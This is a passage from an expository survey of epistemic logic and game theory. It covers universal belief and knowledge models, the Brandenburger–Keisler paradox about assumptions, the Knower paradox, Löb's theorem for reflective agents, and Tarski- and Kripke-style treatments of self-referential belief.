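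Meier (2006) did the reverse in *Finitely Additive Beliefs and Universal Type Spaces*, keeping additivity and giving up continuity. He studied probabilities that add up correctly over finitely many events but not necessarily over infinitely many. A probabilistic version of the sober and drunk records shows that these beliefs have no universal type space if every set of states counts as an event. Leonard Savage's axioms, a standard account of rational choice, guarantee only finitely additive probabilities, so the theorem that gives probabilistic beliefs a universal space may not apply to an agent that satisfies them.

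Whether the countable levels suffice can also depend on the basic facts, and may depend on how rich the states are and which events the modeller considers interesting. In *The Hierarchical Approach to Modeling Knowledge and Common Knowledge*, Fagin, Geanakoplos and colleagues (1999) give general conditions under which the levels suffice, and show that countably additive probability meets one of them.

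### Limiting the depth or the events

Knowledge spaces are stricter than the belief models of Ann and Bob in which an agent can be wrong, but relaxing the requirements does not make a universal model possible. According to Roy and Pacuit, Martin Meier proved in 2005 that no universal model exists for arbitrary possibility relations, so the obstacle remains even if beliefs may be false and agents may be mistaken about what they believe.

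Several authors have obtained positive results by limiting what the model has to cover. In *Hierarchies of knowledge*, Heifetz and Samet build a standard space for each ordinal, much as Mertens and Zamir did for probabilities. The states of each space are all the hierarchies of knowledge of that length in which each agent considers the actual situation possible, knows what she knows, and has knowledge that agrees across levels. The first condition has no counterpart for probabilities, because probabilistic beliefs can be wrong. Every knowledge space without duplicate states has an exact copy inside one of these standard spaces, at the latest the one for the next limit ordinal above its rank.

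Every pattern of knowledge, however complicated, can therefore be modeled, but no single space contains them all. Heifetz and Samet also consider joining the standard spaces of all ordinals. The result is too large to be a set, but it contains a copy of every knowledge space that is a set. If models of this larger size are also allowed, however, some of them don't fit, and the construction has to continue.

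A modeller can instead decide in advance how deep the agents' reasoning may go. Fukuda (2024) shows in *The existence of universal qualitative belief spaces* that a largest model then exists for knowledge, for fallible non-probabilistic belief and for several kinds of probability. In *The Hierarchical construction of a universal qualitative belief space* (2025), he proves that, for knowledge and other non-probabilistic beliefs, this model consists of exactly the coherent hierarchies. These results are compatible with Heifetz and Samet's because the modeller chooses the depth, which may be infinite, and a greater depth can bring in knowledge that the model leaves out.

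Meier's *Universal knowledge-belief structures* (2008) restricts the events instead. His agents have both knowledge and probabilities, but their knowledge applies only to measurable sets of states. A universal space exists under this restriction. Pintér's *On the completeness of the universal knowledge-belief space* (2013) shows that this space, unlike the purely probabilistic one, is not complete, because it lacks a type for some beliefs about its own states.

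### Agents that think in sentences

Roy and Pacuit question the requirement that a knowledge-preserving map respect what agents know about every set of states, including sets that no one could describe. They propose preserving only the truth of sentences in a chosen language. Their language has basic facts, "not", "and", "this agent knows" and "it is common knowledge in this group". Common knowledge is like common belief, with knowledge in place of belief. By this standard, a universal model exists. Its states are complete, consistent lists of sentences, and the map sends each state of any other model to the list of sentences true at that state.

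This standard construction in logic works for the language without common knowledge, but it must be modified when common knowledge is added. For example, an infinite list can contain "everyone knows the coin shows heads", "everyone knows that everyone knows it" and so on, together with "it is not common knowledge that the coin shows heads". Any finite number of these sentences can be true together, so no finite proof refutes the list, but no state makes all of them true.

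Roy and Pacuit's conclusion still holds, because one can build the model differently. Each state of a model has a list of all the sentences true in it. For each such list, we choose one model containing a state with that list, then combine the chosen models as unconnected parts of one space. A language with countably many sentences has at most as many such lists as there are real numbers, so the chosen models form a set. Every state of every model then has a counterpart in the combined space in which the same sentences are true. The method works for any countable language in which the truth of a sentence depends only on the facts and on which states the agents consider possible, consider it possible that others consider possible, and so on.

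Heifetz and Samet's theorem is therefore a mild restriction for an agent whose thoughts are finite sentences, because there is one model that agrees with every other on everything the agent can express. (The theorem about strongest beliefs is harder to avoid, because it already applies to ordinary first-order languages.) But the finite length of the sentences doesn't by itself keep an agent below level ω. The short sentence "Bob's final lapse is at an odd place" describes something that no event of a finite level captures. Roy and Pacuit's language can't express it, so their map may send two states to the same place even though Ann knows the parity in only one of them. If someone offers Ann a bet on the parity, this difference affects what she should do. A richer language would keep the two states apart, but the model would be more complicated. Roy and Pacuit see the same conflict between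 limiting computation, which favours a coarse language, and accounting for behaviour, which favours a fine one, but they do not settle it.

Ordinary cases of endless reasoning seldom need more than the finite levels. Heifetz and Samet give the example of two generals who agree to attack together, at dawn or at twilight. One sends a messenger to tell the other the time, the second sends him back to confirm, the first confirms the confirmation, and so on. Every successful trip adds a level of knowledge, and the model has rank ω. But the finite levels determine everything the generals know, because nothing in the story corresponds to a sober letter at place ω.

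Limiting how deeply agents reason does not guarantee a universal model. In *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty* (2012), Willemien Kets studies players with limited depth of reasoning. In her framework, a type exists for every belief hierarchy of any depth, but no type space contains all the others.

A universal model for a language is also much too large for an agent to store state by state. *Exploiting Belief Bases* (2019) defines the model more compactly for languages of individual belief. Each agent has a belief base, a collection of statements it explicitly believes, and this base determines which states the agent considers possible. The modeller doesn't have to build the universal model level by level. Computation is still a constraint, and the paper proves a lower bound on how hard it is to check whether a sentence is true in this model.

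## Two agents who reason about each other's strongest beliefs

Brandenburger and Keisler proved in 2006 that no belief model of two agents is complete for its own first-order language. In a complete model, each agent can assume any statement in the language about the other that is true in some state. The language contains "not", "and", "every" and "some", and it can express which states an agent considers possible in a given state. The lack of a universal model doesn't imply this result, because a model can be complete without being universal.

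The proof grew out of a puzzle:

> Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

Ann can't believe that Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. If she had this belief and also believed that his assumption is wrong, she would think he was right about her, which means she would think his assumption is right. If she had it but didn't believe that his assumption is wrong, she would think he was mistaken about her, which means she would believe his assumption is wrong. Both cases are contradictory.

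Holliday and Pacuit (2016), in *Beliefs, Propositions, and Definite Descriptions*, imagine that Ann is a contrarian who rejects everything Bob believes apart from tautologies. This can be Bob's strongest belief about her without contradiction. A contradiction arises only if Ann believes that it is his strongest belief about her.

### The diagonal formula

The verbal argument depends on the word "wrong", much as the liar paradox depends on "true", and it moves freely between what Ann believes and what is the case. Brandenburger and Keisler replace "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong" with a condition that mentions only who considers what possible. One of Ann's states satisfies the diagonal formula, D, if every Bob state that she considers possible rules her state out. Write Pᵃ(x, y) for "Ann's state x considers Bob's state y possible" and Pᵇ(y, x) for the reverse. Then

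D(x) = for every y, if Pᵃ(x, y), then not Pᵇ(y, x).

When Ann's state satisfies D, she is sure that Bob is wrong about her, because in every state she considers possible for him, he rules out the state she is actually in.

Now suppose that Ann has a state x in which she believes that Bob assumes D. Every Bob state she considers possible then considers possible exactly those of her states that satisfy D. There are two cases:

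1. If x satisfies D, take any Bob state y that Ann considers possible. There is at least one, by the definition of a belief model. By D, y rules x out. But y considers every state that satisfies D possible, including x.
2. If x does not satisfy D, Ann considers possible some Bob state y that considers x possible. But y considers only states that satisfy D possible, so x satisfies D.

Both cases are contradictory, so no belief model contains such a state. The proof covers only Ann's beliefs about Bob and his about her, not her beliefs about herself.

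A small model shows how this creates a hole:

| State | States of the other agent considered possible |
|---|---|
| a1 | b1 and b2 |
| a2 | b1 only |
| b1 | a1 only |
| b2 | a1 and a2 |

In a1, Ann considers b1 possible, and in b1, Bob considers a1 possible, so a1 does not satisfy D. In a2, Ann considers only b1 possible, and in b1, Bob rules out a2, so a2 satisfies D. D is therefore true only in a2. Bob assumes {a1} in b1 and {a1, a2} in b2, so he does not assume D in any state.

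The modeller can try to repair this by adding a state b3 in which Bob assumes {a2}. Bob can now assume D, but "Bob assumes D" is true in b3 and Ann never believes it. To repair that, the modeller adds a state a3 in which Ann considers only b3 possible. But in b3 Bob rules out a3, so D is now true in a3 as well as a2. Bob still assumes only {a2} in b3, so the model again has a hole at D.

Changing b3 so that it also considers a3 possible doesn't help, because a3 then no longer satisfies D. Only a2 does, so b3 considers too many states possible. The modeller can instead add a state b4 that assumes {a2, a3} and a state a4 that considers only b4 possible, but then a4 also satisfies D. Each repair changes which states satisfy D, so another repair is needed.

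### Where the hole must be

If D is true in none of Ann's states, Bob's failure to assume it is not a hole. This happens in the coin model from the start of the report, where Ann always considers possible some Bob state that considers her own state possible. The proof therefore needs further statements which guarantee that D is true somewhere. Brandenburger and Keisler show that every belief model has a hole at one of these:

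0. The trivial statement, true in all of an agent's states
1. Bob rules out nothing
2. Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing
3. Bob believes that Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing
4. D
5. Bob assumes D

A hole at statement 1, 2, 3 or 5 is a "big hole", meaning that the other agent can't even believe the statement, let alone assume it.

Suppose there is no hole at statements 0 to 3. Then Ann has an open-minded state, in which she considers all of Bob's states possible, and another state x, in which she believes statement 3. State x must satisfy D. If it didn't, Ann in x would consider possible some state y in which Bob considers x possible. Statement 3 is true in y, so Ann in x believes that Bob rules out nothing. Since she considers y possible, Bob rules out nothing in y. He therefore considers all of Ann's states possible in y, and by statement 3 she believes in each of them that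 he rules out nothing. One of these is her open-minded state, so Bob rules out nothing in any of his states. But a belief model must give him at least one state in which he rules something out.

D is therefore true somewhere. If Bob can't assume D, there is a hole at statement 4. If he can, Ann can't believe that he does, so there is a hole at statement 5.

The coin model has a hole at statement 2. In b1, Bob rules out nothing, and in a1, Ann is certain that he is in b1, so the statement is true in a1 and false in a2. Bob never believes it, because he considers either both of Ann's states possible or only a2. The four-state model in the table has a second hole, at statement 1, because Bob rules out nothing only in b2, and Ann is never certain that he is in b2.

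The list needs statement 5. Brandenburger and Keisler show this with a family of models. In the smallest, Ann has three states, p, q and r, and Bob has seven, one for each nonempty set of her states that he might assume. In p, Ann considers all seven of Bob's states possible. In q, the only state she considers possible is the one in which Bob assumes {p, q, r}, and in r, it is the one in which he assumes {q}. The model has no hole at statements 0 to 3. It has none at statement 4 either, because D is true only in r and Bob can assume {r}. But Ann has no state in which she believes that Bob assumes {r}, so there is a hole at statement 5.

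### Strongest beliefs, held in both directions

In the model just described, Bob can assume any nonempty set of Ann's states, but she can't assume every set of his. Brandenburger and Keisler conclude from such one-sided models that the difficulty comes from requiring completeness in both directions at once.

The theorem also requires agents to have assumptions (strongest beliefs), not just beliefs. Suppose each agent has infinitely many types, paired one-to-one with the other agent's states, and each type is certain that the other agent is in the state paired with it. If a statement in any language is true in some state, the type paired with that state believes it. The puzzle about Ann and Bob causes no contradiction here because Bob never assumes D.

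This model makes every belief available, but an agent in it can't believe that Bob will choose heads without also being certain of his exact type, and therefore of everything he believes. With the stronger notion, an agent can believe one thing about Bob and remain open-minded about everything else.

Brandenburger and Keisler prove that a modal language (one built with operators such as "Ann assumes that") has no complete model if the language contains D and "assumes", even without "believes". They leave open whether the corresponding language with "believes" but without "assumes" has a complete model.

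### Languages without "not"

If the agents' language lacks negation, complete models exist. Brandenburger and Keisler define a positive language, which has "and", "or", "every", "some", "believes" and "assumes", and can express that an agent in one state considers another state possible. They construct a model that is complete for this language for any game in which the players have finitely or countably many strategies.

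The construction uses topology. A set of states is closed if it contains every state that its members approach as a limit. Brandenburger and Keisler start with compact strategy spaces, in which closed sets and compact sets are the same, and use infinite sequences of zeros and ones as types. There are enough of these sequences to give each agent a type for every nonempty closed set of the other's states, with similar types assuming similar sets. Each basic statement in the positive language is true on a closed set of states, and combining statements in the ways the language allows always gives another closed set. So each positive statement that is true in at least one state has a type that assumes it. Adding negation would break this, because the states outside a closed set usually do not form a closed set.

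If a model is complete for its positive language, that language cannot express D. If it could, it could also express all six statements on the list, and one of them would be a hole. But the language can express the negation of D, as "Ann considers possible some Bob state that considers her state possible". In the topological model this means D is not closed, so some of Ann's states do not satisfy D even though states that satisfy it come arbitrarily close to them. Bob can assume D together with these limiting states, but not D alone.

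Without "not", the agents can still express some denials of belief. If Bob has only two moves, heads and tails, "Ann does not believe that Bob will choose heads" is equivalent to the positive statement "Ann considers it possible that Bob will choose tails". But the agents can no longer, in general, deny that someone considers a given state possible, and D depends on such a denial.

### Reducing two agents to one

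Abramsky and Zvesper (2010), in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, explain the role of negation by reducing the two-agent argument to the one-agent diagonal argument that Lawvere had put in general form. They combine the two agents' possibility relations into a single relation between Ann's states. This relation links x to x′ if Ann in x considers possible some Bob state in which Bob considers x′ possible. Suppose that Ann in x believes that Bob assumes a statement p about her. Then in every Bob state she considers possible, Bob considers possible exactly the states where p is true, so the combined relation links x to exactly those states. In effect, Ann in x assumes p about herself.

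Now let Q be the negation of D, let O be any operation on truth values, such as "not", and let p be the statement O(Q). Suppose that in some state x Ann believes that Bob assumes p. By the combined relation, p is true in x exactly when x leads back to itself, which is what Q means. Q and O(Q) therefore have the same truth value in x. This can't happen if O is "not", so the impossibility theorem follows. But it can happen if changing O's input from false to true never changes its output from true to false, because every such operation leaves at least one truth value unchanged. All operations definable in a positive language are of this kind, so the argument produces no contradiction there.

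Abramsky and Zvesper extend the result to chains of agents, such as Ann believing that Bob believes that Carol assumes a statement about Ann. With these three agents, D becomes the condition that no chain of possibilities leads from Ann's state through Bob and Carol back to the same state, and Ann can't believe that Bob believes that Carol assumes D. Only the last agent in the chain needs a strongest belief. Abramsky and Zvesper also prove a converse, which explains why "believes" comes before "assumes" in the original puzzle. For the whole chain to let the first agent, in effect, assume every statement about the last, an earlier link needs exactly the ability to believe every statement in a chosen collection.

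They also obtain complete models by a standard method in computer science, which builds the types level by level until another level adds nothing. The result is both complete and universal for its kind, so the two standards coincide here. One version, which can be built from the finite levels alone, uses Stone spaces, a class of compact spaces. It resembles Brandenburger and Keisler's topological model, except that exactly one type corresponds to each set that an agent can assume. Another version uses no topology and lets agents assume any set with fewer than κ members, where κ is an inaccessible cardinal. With fewer than κ strategies, each agent has at least κ states, so neither can consider all of the other's states possible, and the hole is at statement 0, the trivial one.

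### Whether Ann must know her own mind

Holliday and Pacuit doubt that the paradox depends on strongest beliefs. Suppose Ann believes that the strangest proposition Bob believes is S, where S is the proposition that Ann believes that the strangest proposition Bob believes is false. If S is true, Ann believes that S is false, and if she is correct about her own beliefs, S is false. If S is false, Ann doesn't have the belief that S describes, and if she is aware of what she doesn't believe, she believes that S is false, which makes S true. The same argument works for the boldest or the most interesting proposition that Bob believes, so denying that Bob has a logically strongest belief doesn't avoid the paradox.

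This version also requires Ann to have consistent beliefs, be correct about what she believes, and notice what she does not believe. These requirements are close to the principles behind the Knower paradox, which concerns a single agent. Holliday and Pacuit use this connection to argue that the second agent matters less than it seems to. Their formal proof involves only Ann's beliefs, and the description need not refer to Bob, but Brandenburger and Keisler's formal proof holds whatever Ann believes about herself. The puzzle about strange propositions would not arise for an agent that was often mistaken about its own beliefs, but that agent would still be unable to believe that Bob assumes D.

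Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, makes the same distinction by comparing the puzzle with Moore's paradox. G. E. Moore's sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe it" can be true of someone who can't sensibly believe it. But an agent with consistent beliefs and poor access to its own mind can believe it. Yamada's example has two states. In the first, it is dry and the agent is certain of being in the second. In the second, it is raining and the agent is certain of being in the first. So in the first state, the agent believes that it is raining and that it doesn't believe it is raining. An agent with consistent beliefs can't believe this if, whenever it believes something, it also believes that it believes it.

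"Bob assumes D" is different, because consistency alone prevents Ann from believing it even though it can be true. Yamada proves that in the ordinary logic of a single agent's belief, an agent whose only constraint is consistency can believe anything except a contradiction. He concludes that the paradox is Moorean only in a generalised sense and that its source is a diagonal argument like Russell's. The generalised sense is not very informative, because a statement counts as Moorean if it is equivalent to "this is so, and Ann does not believe it", and any statement that Ann can never believe meets that condition.

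Yamada's analysis also shows that the usual modal logic of belief can't define D, because D refers back from Bob's states to the particular state of Ann's where the chain began. Hybrid logic, which can name states, can define D, as Pacuit (2007) had suggested in *Understanding the Brandenburger-Keisler paradox*. Brandenburger and Keisler's own modal version adds D to the language as a separate symbol.

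### Infinitely many agents and tolerated contradictions

Ann's belief in the paradox is indirectly about her own beliefs, and the paradox may seem to depend on this loop. In *A Non-Self-Referential Paradox in Epistemic Game Theory*, Karimi (2018) tries to remove the loop by adapting a paradox of Stephen Yablo's. Yablo listed infinitely many sentences, each of which denies the truth of all later ones. None refers to itself, yet no assignment of truth values fits them all. Karimi replaces Ann and Bob with two infinite sequences of players, A₁, A₂, … and B₁, B₂, …. Each Aᵢ believes that Bᵢ assumes that every later Aⱼ (j > i) believes that Bⱼ's assumption is wrong.

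Suppose A₁ believes that B₁'s assumption is correct. Then every later A, including A₂, believes that the corresponding B is wrong. But A₂ believes that B₂ assumes exactly this about every A after A₂, so A₂ should think B₂ is right. If A₁ instead believes that B₁ is wrong, then some later A believes that the corresponding B is right, and the same reasoning applies to that A.

Karimi's verbal argument infers what the later players actually believe from what A₁ believes about them, so A₁ has to be right about other people. The corresponding step in the two-agent puzzle is easier to justify, because Ann's belief is about her own beliefs and she may be a good judge of those. The result therefore avoids direct self-reference but needs an additional premise about how well the agents know one another. Karimi also gives a version with only two agents and an infinite sequence of times. In this version,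 Ann always believes that Bob assumes that at every later time she will believe his assumption is wrong.

In *A Yabloesque paradox in epistemic game theory*, Başkent (2018) also constructs a version with infinitely many players and gives a model in which the paradoxical statement holds. The model uses paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every other statement. *Some non-classical approaches to the Brandenburger–Keisler paradox* (Başkent, 2015) describes the paradox as solved in models based on paraconsistent logic and on a set theory that allows sets to contain themselves. According to Karimi's summary of that paper, the paradox persists in both settings. The two descriptions are compatible for paraconsistent logic, because the model includes the belief that classical logic excludes, and the contradiction remains without implying every other statement. Whether this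 counts as representing the belief depends on whether one accepts contradictory statements in a description of an agent's state.

### Thinking of a statement without assuming it

Brandenburger and Keisler interpret their theorem as a limit on the players of a game. A game theorist can build a belief model and describe it in first-order logic. Unless the theorist has some privileged position, the players should be able to do the same. Brandenburger and Keisler argue that there are then statements the players can think about but can't assume.

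The premise is demanding because the players' language has to cover their own strategies and beliefs, as well as the complete pattern of who considers which states possible. An agent without this overview may be unable to formulate D. Also, "can think about" means only that the modeller has put the statement into the agent's language. A belief model does not represent an agent entertaining a statement that it neither believes nor rejects. Tohmé's theorem, which identifies incompleteness with unawareness, supports nearly the opposite interpretation of a similar gap, as something the agent has failed to think of. The mathematics is compatible with both interpretations.

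Being unable to assume a statement can also be a small loss, because an agent may still be able to believe it. In the four-state model, Bob can't assume D, but a modeller could add one state for Bob in which he believes it. In a larger model, he may believe D in many states while also believing other things. To assume D, he would have to consider every state that satisfies D possible and believe nothing about Ann that doesn't follow from D, and people's beliefs about each other seldom amount to one short formula.

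A hole at statement 5 is more serious, because it is a truth about Bob that Ann can't believe in any way. Suppose that in the model with three and seven states Bob assumes {r}, and that Carol, an outside observer, knows this and tells Ann. If Ann becomes certain of it, she enters a state that was not in the model. If Bob's state rules out this new state, then the new state satisfies D, and Bob no longer assumes all of D. If Bob's state doesn't rule it out, he considers possible a state that fails to satisfy D. Either way, Ann's belief that Bob assumes D is false. Carol can believe it without this problem, since D doesn't depend on what she believes.

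This example also shows that the modeller can extend the model so that Ann believes any particular arrangement of Bob's beliefs. For instance, the modeller can add a state in which she is certain that Bob considers only r possible. But she can't believe a description of Bob's beliefs that depends on the whole model, including the state she would be in if she believed it.

### What game theorists want complete models for

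Game theorists want complete models to explain how rational players behave in games with several moves. Brandenburger (2001), in *The Power of Paradox*, uses the Centipede game as an example. Ann starts with two stacks of coins, worth $2 and $1. She can take the larger stack and leave Bob the smaller one, or pass both to him. If she passes, an umpire adds $2 to the larger stack. Bob can then take $4 and leave Ann $1, or pass the stacks back. If he passes, the umpire adds $2 to the smaller stack. Ann can then take $4 and leave Bob $3, or pass again, which gives Bob $6 and Ann $3.

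Backward induction starts from the last move, where Ann would take $4 rather than $3. Bob, expecting this, would take $4 at his move rather than end up with $3. Ann should therefore take $2 at once, although both players would do better if they kept passing for a while. People in experiments don't usually stop immediately. Theorists want to know exactly which beliefs lead to the backward-induction outcome, so they can tell which ones these people might lack.

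Common belief in rationality is not enough if beliefs are ordinary probabilities. Brandenburger traces the problem to events of probability zero. If Bob was certain that Ann would take the money and she passes, his original probabilities don't determine what he should believe next. He needs conditional beliefs that cover such surprises, and he may need an explanation of Ann's move that is consistent with her being rational. A model with few types may lack such an explanation only because the modeller left out the relevant type, which a complete model is meant to prevent.

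Brandenburger and Keisler cite two analyses that rely on completeness, one of their own with Amanda Friedenberg and one by Battigalli and Siniscalchi from 2002. Each starts from conditions on the players' rationality and beliefs and derives a different procedure for eliminating strategies. Both procedures give the backward-induction outcome in games where players see all earlier moves and certain ties between payoffs don't occur. The analyses are consistent with the impossibility theorem because their topological assumptions in effect restrict the players' language.

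These restrictions come from the mathematics of each model rather than from an account of what players can think. Brandenburger and Keisler therefore ask whether a logic could impose such restrictions explicitly. The logic would need a complete model for every game, and it would have to express that a player is rational, that the other player believes this, and so on. In the complete models, those statements would have to yield the known solution procedures. The positive language has complete models for games with finitely or countably many strategies, but their paper does not establish that it meets the other requirements.

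## An agent that reasons in sentences about its own beliefs

Brandenburger and Keisler's models have a hole whatever Ann believes about her own mind. Now suppose that her beliefs are sentences and that "knows" and "believes" are predicates. By the diagonal lemma, some sentences in her language are then equivalent to claims about whether she knows or believes them. A few principles that seem harmless for a reasonable agent contradict each other when applied to these sentences, even without Bob.

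### The Knower, and a version for belief

Let N be a sentence equivalent to "Ann does not know N". Richard Montague proved in 1963 that two principles about knowledge cannot both hold in a language that contains N. The principle of truth is that whatever Ann knows is true. Necessitation is the rule that Ann knows whatever the theory describing her can prove. The contradiction takes four lines:

1. If Ann knows N, then N is true, by the principle of truth.
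2. If N is true, then Ann does not know N, because N is equivalent to that claim.
3. So if Ann knew N, she would not know it. She therefore does not know N, which makes N true.
4. The first three lines prove N, so by necessitation Ann knows N. This contradicts line 3.

Logicians call this the Knower paradox. The proof doesn't assume that Ann is aware of what she knows, or that she draws conclusions from it. Necessitation is an idealisation, since nobody knows every provable sentence, but the argument uses it only once, on a sentence with a three-line proof. David Kaplan and Montague had already shown in 1960 that a weaker assumption is enough, namely that Ann knows one instance of the principle of truth, "if Ann knows N, then N is true", and knows what follows from it.

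Carol, the outside observer, can know N without any trouble, because N is about Ann's knowledge and not about Carol's.

The principle of truth is wrong for belief, because people believe falsehoods. In *A note on syntactical treatments of modality*, Richmond Thomason proved a version of the theorem that does not assume it. Here Ann may have false beliefs, but for every sentence P, she believes "if I believe P, then P". She also believes elementary logic and arithmetic, and she believes whatever follows from her beliefs (closure). Whenever she believes something, she also believes that she believes it (positive introspection). Let L be a sentence equivalent to "Ann does not believe L".

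1. Ann believes "if I believe L, then L", because she trusts all her beliefs.
2. She also believes that L is equivalent to "I do not believe L". So she believes that if she believed L, she would not believe it, and she concludes that she does not believe L.
3. That conclusion is equivalent to L, so she believes L.
4. By positive introspection, she believes that she believes L. This contradicts her conclusion in line 2, and since everything follows from a contradiction, she believes every sentence.

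Ann's beliefs are now inconsistent, but the theory that describes her is still consistent. The theory becomes inconsistent if it also requires her beliefs to be consistent.

### Löb's theorem for belief

Thomason's Ann trusts all of her beliefs. A theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that trusting even one has a surprising consequence. The theorem was about provability in arithmetic, but the logician Raymond Smullyan later pointed out that a reasoner who believes sentences closely parallels a mathematical system that proves them. The preprint *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) uses this parallel to extend the theorem to the standard logics of knowledge and belief.

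The theorem holds if Ann meets four conditions:

- **Self-reference.** For any sentence P, her language has a sentence S equivalent to "if Ann believes S, then P".
- **Closure.** If she believes an implication and its first part, she believes its second part.
- **Positive introspection.** If she believes something, she believes that she believes it.
- **Necessitation.** She believes whatever the theory can prove, including that she satisfies closure and positive introspection.

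Suppose Ann believes "if I believe the coin shows heads, then it does". By Löb's theorem, she then believes the coin shows heads. The proof uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if Ann believes S, then the coin shows heads".

1. Ann believes that S is equivalent to "if I believe S, then heads".
2. By closure, she would believe "if I believe S, then heads" if she believed S. The theory proves this, so she believes it.
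3. By positive introspection, she would also believe that she believes S. She believes this too.
4. From these two beliefs she concludes: "If I believe S, then I believe heads."
5. She trusts herself about heads, so she concludes: "If I believe S, then heads."
6. This is equivalent to S, so she believes S.
7. By positive introspection, she believes that she believes S.
8. By closure with her conclusion in step 5, she believes heads.

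Ann never looked at the coin. If she also believes "if I believe the coin shows tails, then it does", the same steps lead her to believe that it shows tails. Someone who has just looked under the cup and seen heads can safely believe "if I believe the coin shows heads, then it does", because she already believes that it shows heads. Ann's mistake is to adopt the principle before she has any other reason to believe the sentence it covers. Smullyan called a reasoner modest if she trusts only those beliefs for which she already has a proof. By Löb's theorem, Ann must be modest if she is consistent and meets the four conditions.

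Löb was answering Leon Henkin's question about a sentence that is equivalent to its own provability. The corresponding sentence H for Ann is equivalent to "Ann believes H". Since H is true if she believes it, she trusts herself about H and therefore believes it. This leads to no contradiction, and her believing H makes H true.

### The standard logics of knowledge and belief

Philosophers and computer scientists usually describe knowledge with a logic called S5. Its principles are truth, closure, necessitation and negative introspection (if Ann doesn't know something, she knows that she doesn't). Together they imply positive introspection. The knowledge spaces that group indistinguishable states into cells all satisfy S5. The usual logic of belief, KD45, replaces truth with the weaker requirement that Ann's beliefs are consistent, and assumes both kinds of introspection as separate principles.

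Ahrenbach shows that both logics become inconsistent if self-referential sentences are added to them. In S5, the principle of truth is a theorem for every sentence, so by necessitation Ann knows "if I know the coin shows heads, then it shows heads". Löb's theorem then implies that she knows the coin shows heads, and the same argument implies that she knows it shows tails. By the principle of truth, the coin shows both heads and tails.

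In KD45, Ann never believes a contradiction. The sentence "if Ann believes a contradiction, then it is true" therefore holds, since its first part is always false. By necessitation, Ann believes this sentence. By Löb's theorem, she then believes the contradiction, which KD45 forbids. This result has the same form as Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent system of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

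The proof through Löb's theorem uses positive introspection, but shorter proofs do without it. Montague's four-line proof refutes S5 using only truth and necessitation. In KD45, negative introspection leads to a contradiction even without positive introspection. L is equivalent to the claim that Ann does not believe L. If she does not believe L, she believes that she doesn't, and so she believes L. This proves that she believes L, and by necessitation she believes that she believes it. But because she believes L, she also believes that she doesn't believe it, so her beliefs are again contradictory.

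Other logics in Ahrenbach's survey fail in similar ways. Jaakko Hintikka's logic of knowledge omits negative introspection but keeps truth and positive introspection. Kraus and Lehmann's 1988 logic covers both knowledge and belief. One of its theorems is that Ann believes her own beliefs are true, which was Thomason's condition.

Defenders of S5 and KD45 can reply that the logics are consistent as most people use them. In those logics "Ann believes that" is an operator on sets of states, and nothing guarantees that a set corresponding to N exists. For example, a model with one state, s, in which Ann considers only s possible, satisfies every principle of both logics. In this model, N would have to be a set containing exactly those states in which Ann does not know N. If N is {s}, Ann knows N in s, so s should not be in the set. If N is empty, she does not know N in s, so s should be in the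 set. So no such set exists in the model, and a defender can say that N expresses nothing that Ann could know or fail to know.

Ahrenbach offers two answers. One is that the logic of common knowledge already contains self-reference, because "it is common knowledge that the coin shows heads" is equivalent to "the coin shows heads, and everyone knows that this is common knowledge". This comparison is weak because the procedure for finding the states in which heads is common knowledge fails for N. The procedure starts with all the states in which the coin shows heads, deletes those in which someone does not know that the true state is among the ones left, and repeats until nothing changes. It works because removing states from a set never makes it easier to know that the true state is in the set. N contains a "not" that reverses this, so shrinking the set brings back states that were just removed.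 Brandenburger and Keisler's positive language avoids their paradox by excluding such reversals.

Ahrenbach also answers that humans can reason about self-referential sentences and that any advanced artificial agent will be able to as well. How much this matters depends on what the logic is for. A modeller who uses S5 to record which sides of the coin Ann can rule out loses nothing by omitting N, even if Ann can say it aloud. But if the agent is a program that stores sentences and derives new ones by fixed rules, whether it will ever derive a given sentence is a fact about code numbers. A program that can express enough arithmetic can express this fact, so its language contains a version of N even if the designer included no symbol for knowledge. Changing the notation can't remove N, so at least one of the other principles must be false of that program.

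### Ranking the sentences or leaving some without a value

Keeping belief as an operator limits what an agent can believe. In Nicolai and Stern's example, Ann has no direct way to think that everything Mary believes is true, and she has no beliefs about L because the language does not contain it.

Alfred Tarski's solution to the liar paradox keeps the predicate but divides it into levels. Applied to belief, it gives Ann a predicate "believes₀" for sentences that don't mention belief, "believes₁" for sentences that may mention belief₀, and so on. She can form the sentence "Ann does not believe₀ this sentence". Because the sentence mentions belief₀, she can't believe₀ it. The sentence is therefore true, and she can believe₁ it. She can still introspect, but only from the next level up. If she believes₀ something, she can believe₁ that she believes₀ it.

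Tarski's levels give every sentence a truth value, but the agents must know which level they are on. Suppose Ann thinks that most of what Bob believes about her is false, and Bob thinks the same about Ann. Ann's belief must be on a higher level than every belief of Bob's that it covers, including his belief about hers, and his must be on a higher level than hers for the same reason. These requirements can't both be met. Saul Kripke raised this objection in 1975, using two people who each comment on the other's truthfulness. Neither comment is paradoxical in ordinary circumstances, yet no assignment of levels lets each person talk about everything the other said.

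Kripke's own theory has a single predicate and leaves some sentences without a truth value. A version for belief starts with the sentences about the coin, which are true or false in each state. At the next stage, "Ann believes the coin shows heads" becomes true in a state if heads is true in every state she considers possible, and false if heads is false in at least one of them. "Ann believes that she believes the coin shows heads" then receives a value, and the process continues through infinitely many stages until no more sentences receive values. If Ann considers only her own state possible, L never receives a value, because it could receive one only if it already had one.

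L is not among the sentences that Ann believes, but the modeller still can't report this by saying that Ann does not believe L, because that report is equivalent to L, which has no value. The modeller therefore has to describe Ann in a language that she doesn't have. Ordinary logic also no longer holds in full, since "L or not L" has no value either.

Volker Halbach, Hannes Leitgeb and Philip Welch (2003) kept ordinary logic and asked instead which possibility relations allow every sentence of a language with a belief predicate to be true or false in every state. The relation in the one-state model above does not. Neither does an endless chain, even though it has no loop. In the first state of such a chain, Ann considers only the second possible, in the second only the third, and so on. Let Y be equivalent to "however many times one writes 'Ann believes that' in front of Y, the result is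 false". Writing the phrase once gives a sentence that is true in a state if Y is true in the next state, and writing it twice gives one that is true if Y is true in the state after that. So Y is true in a state exactly if it is false in every later one, which is Yablo's paradox again.

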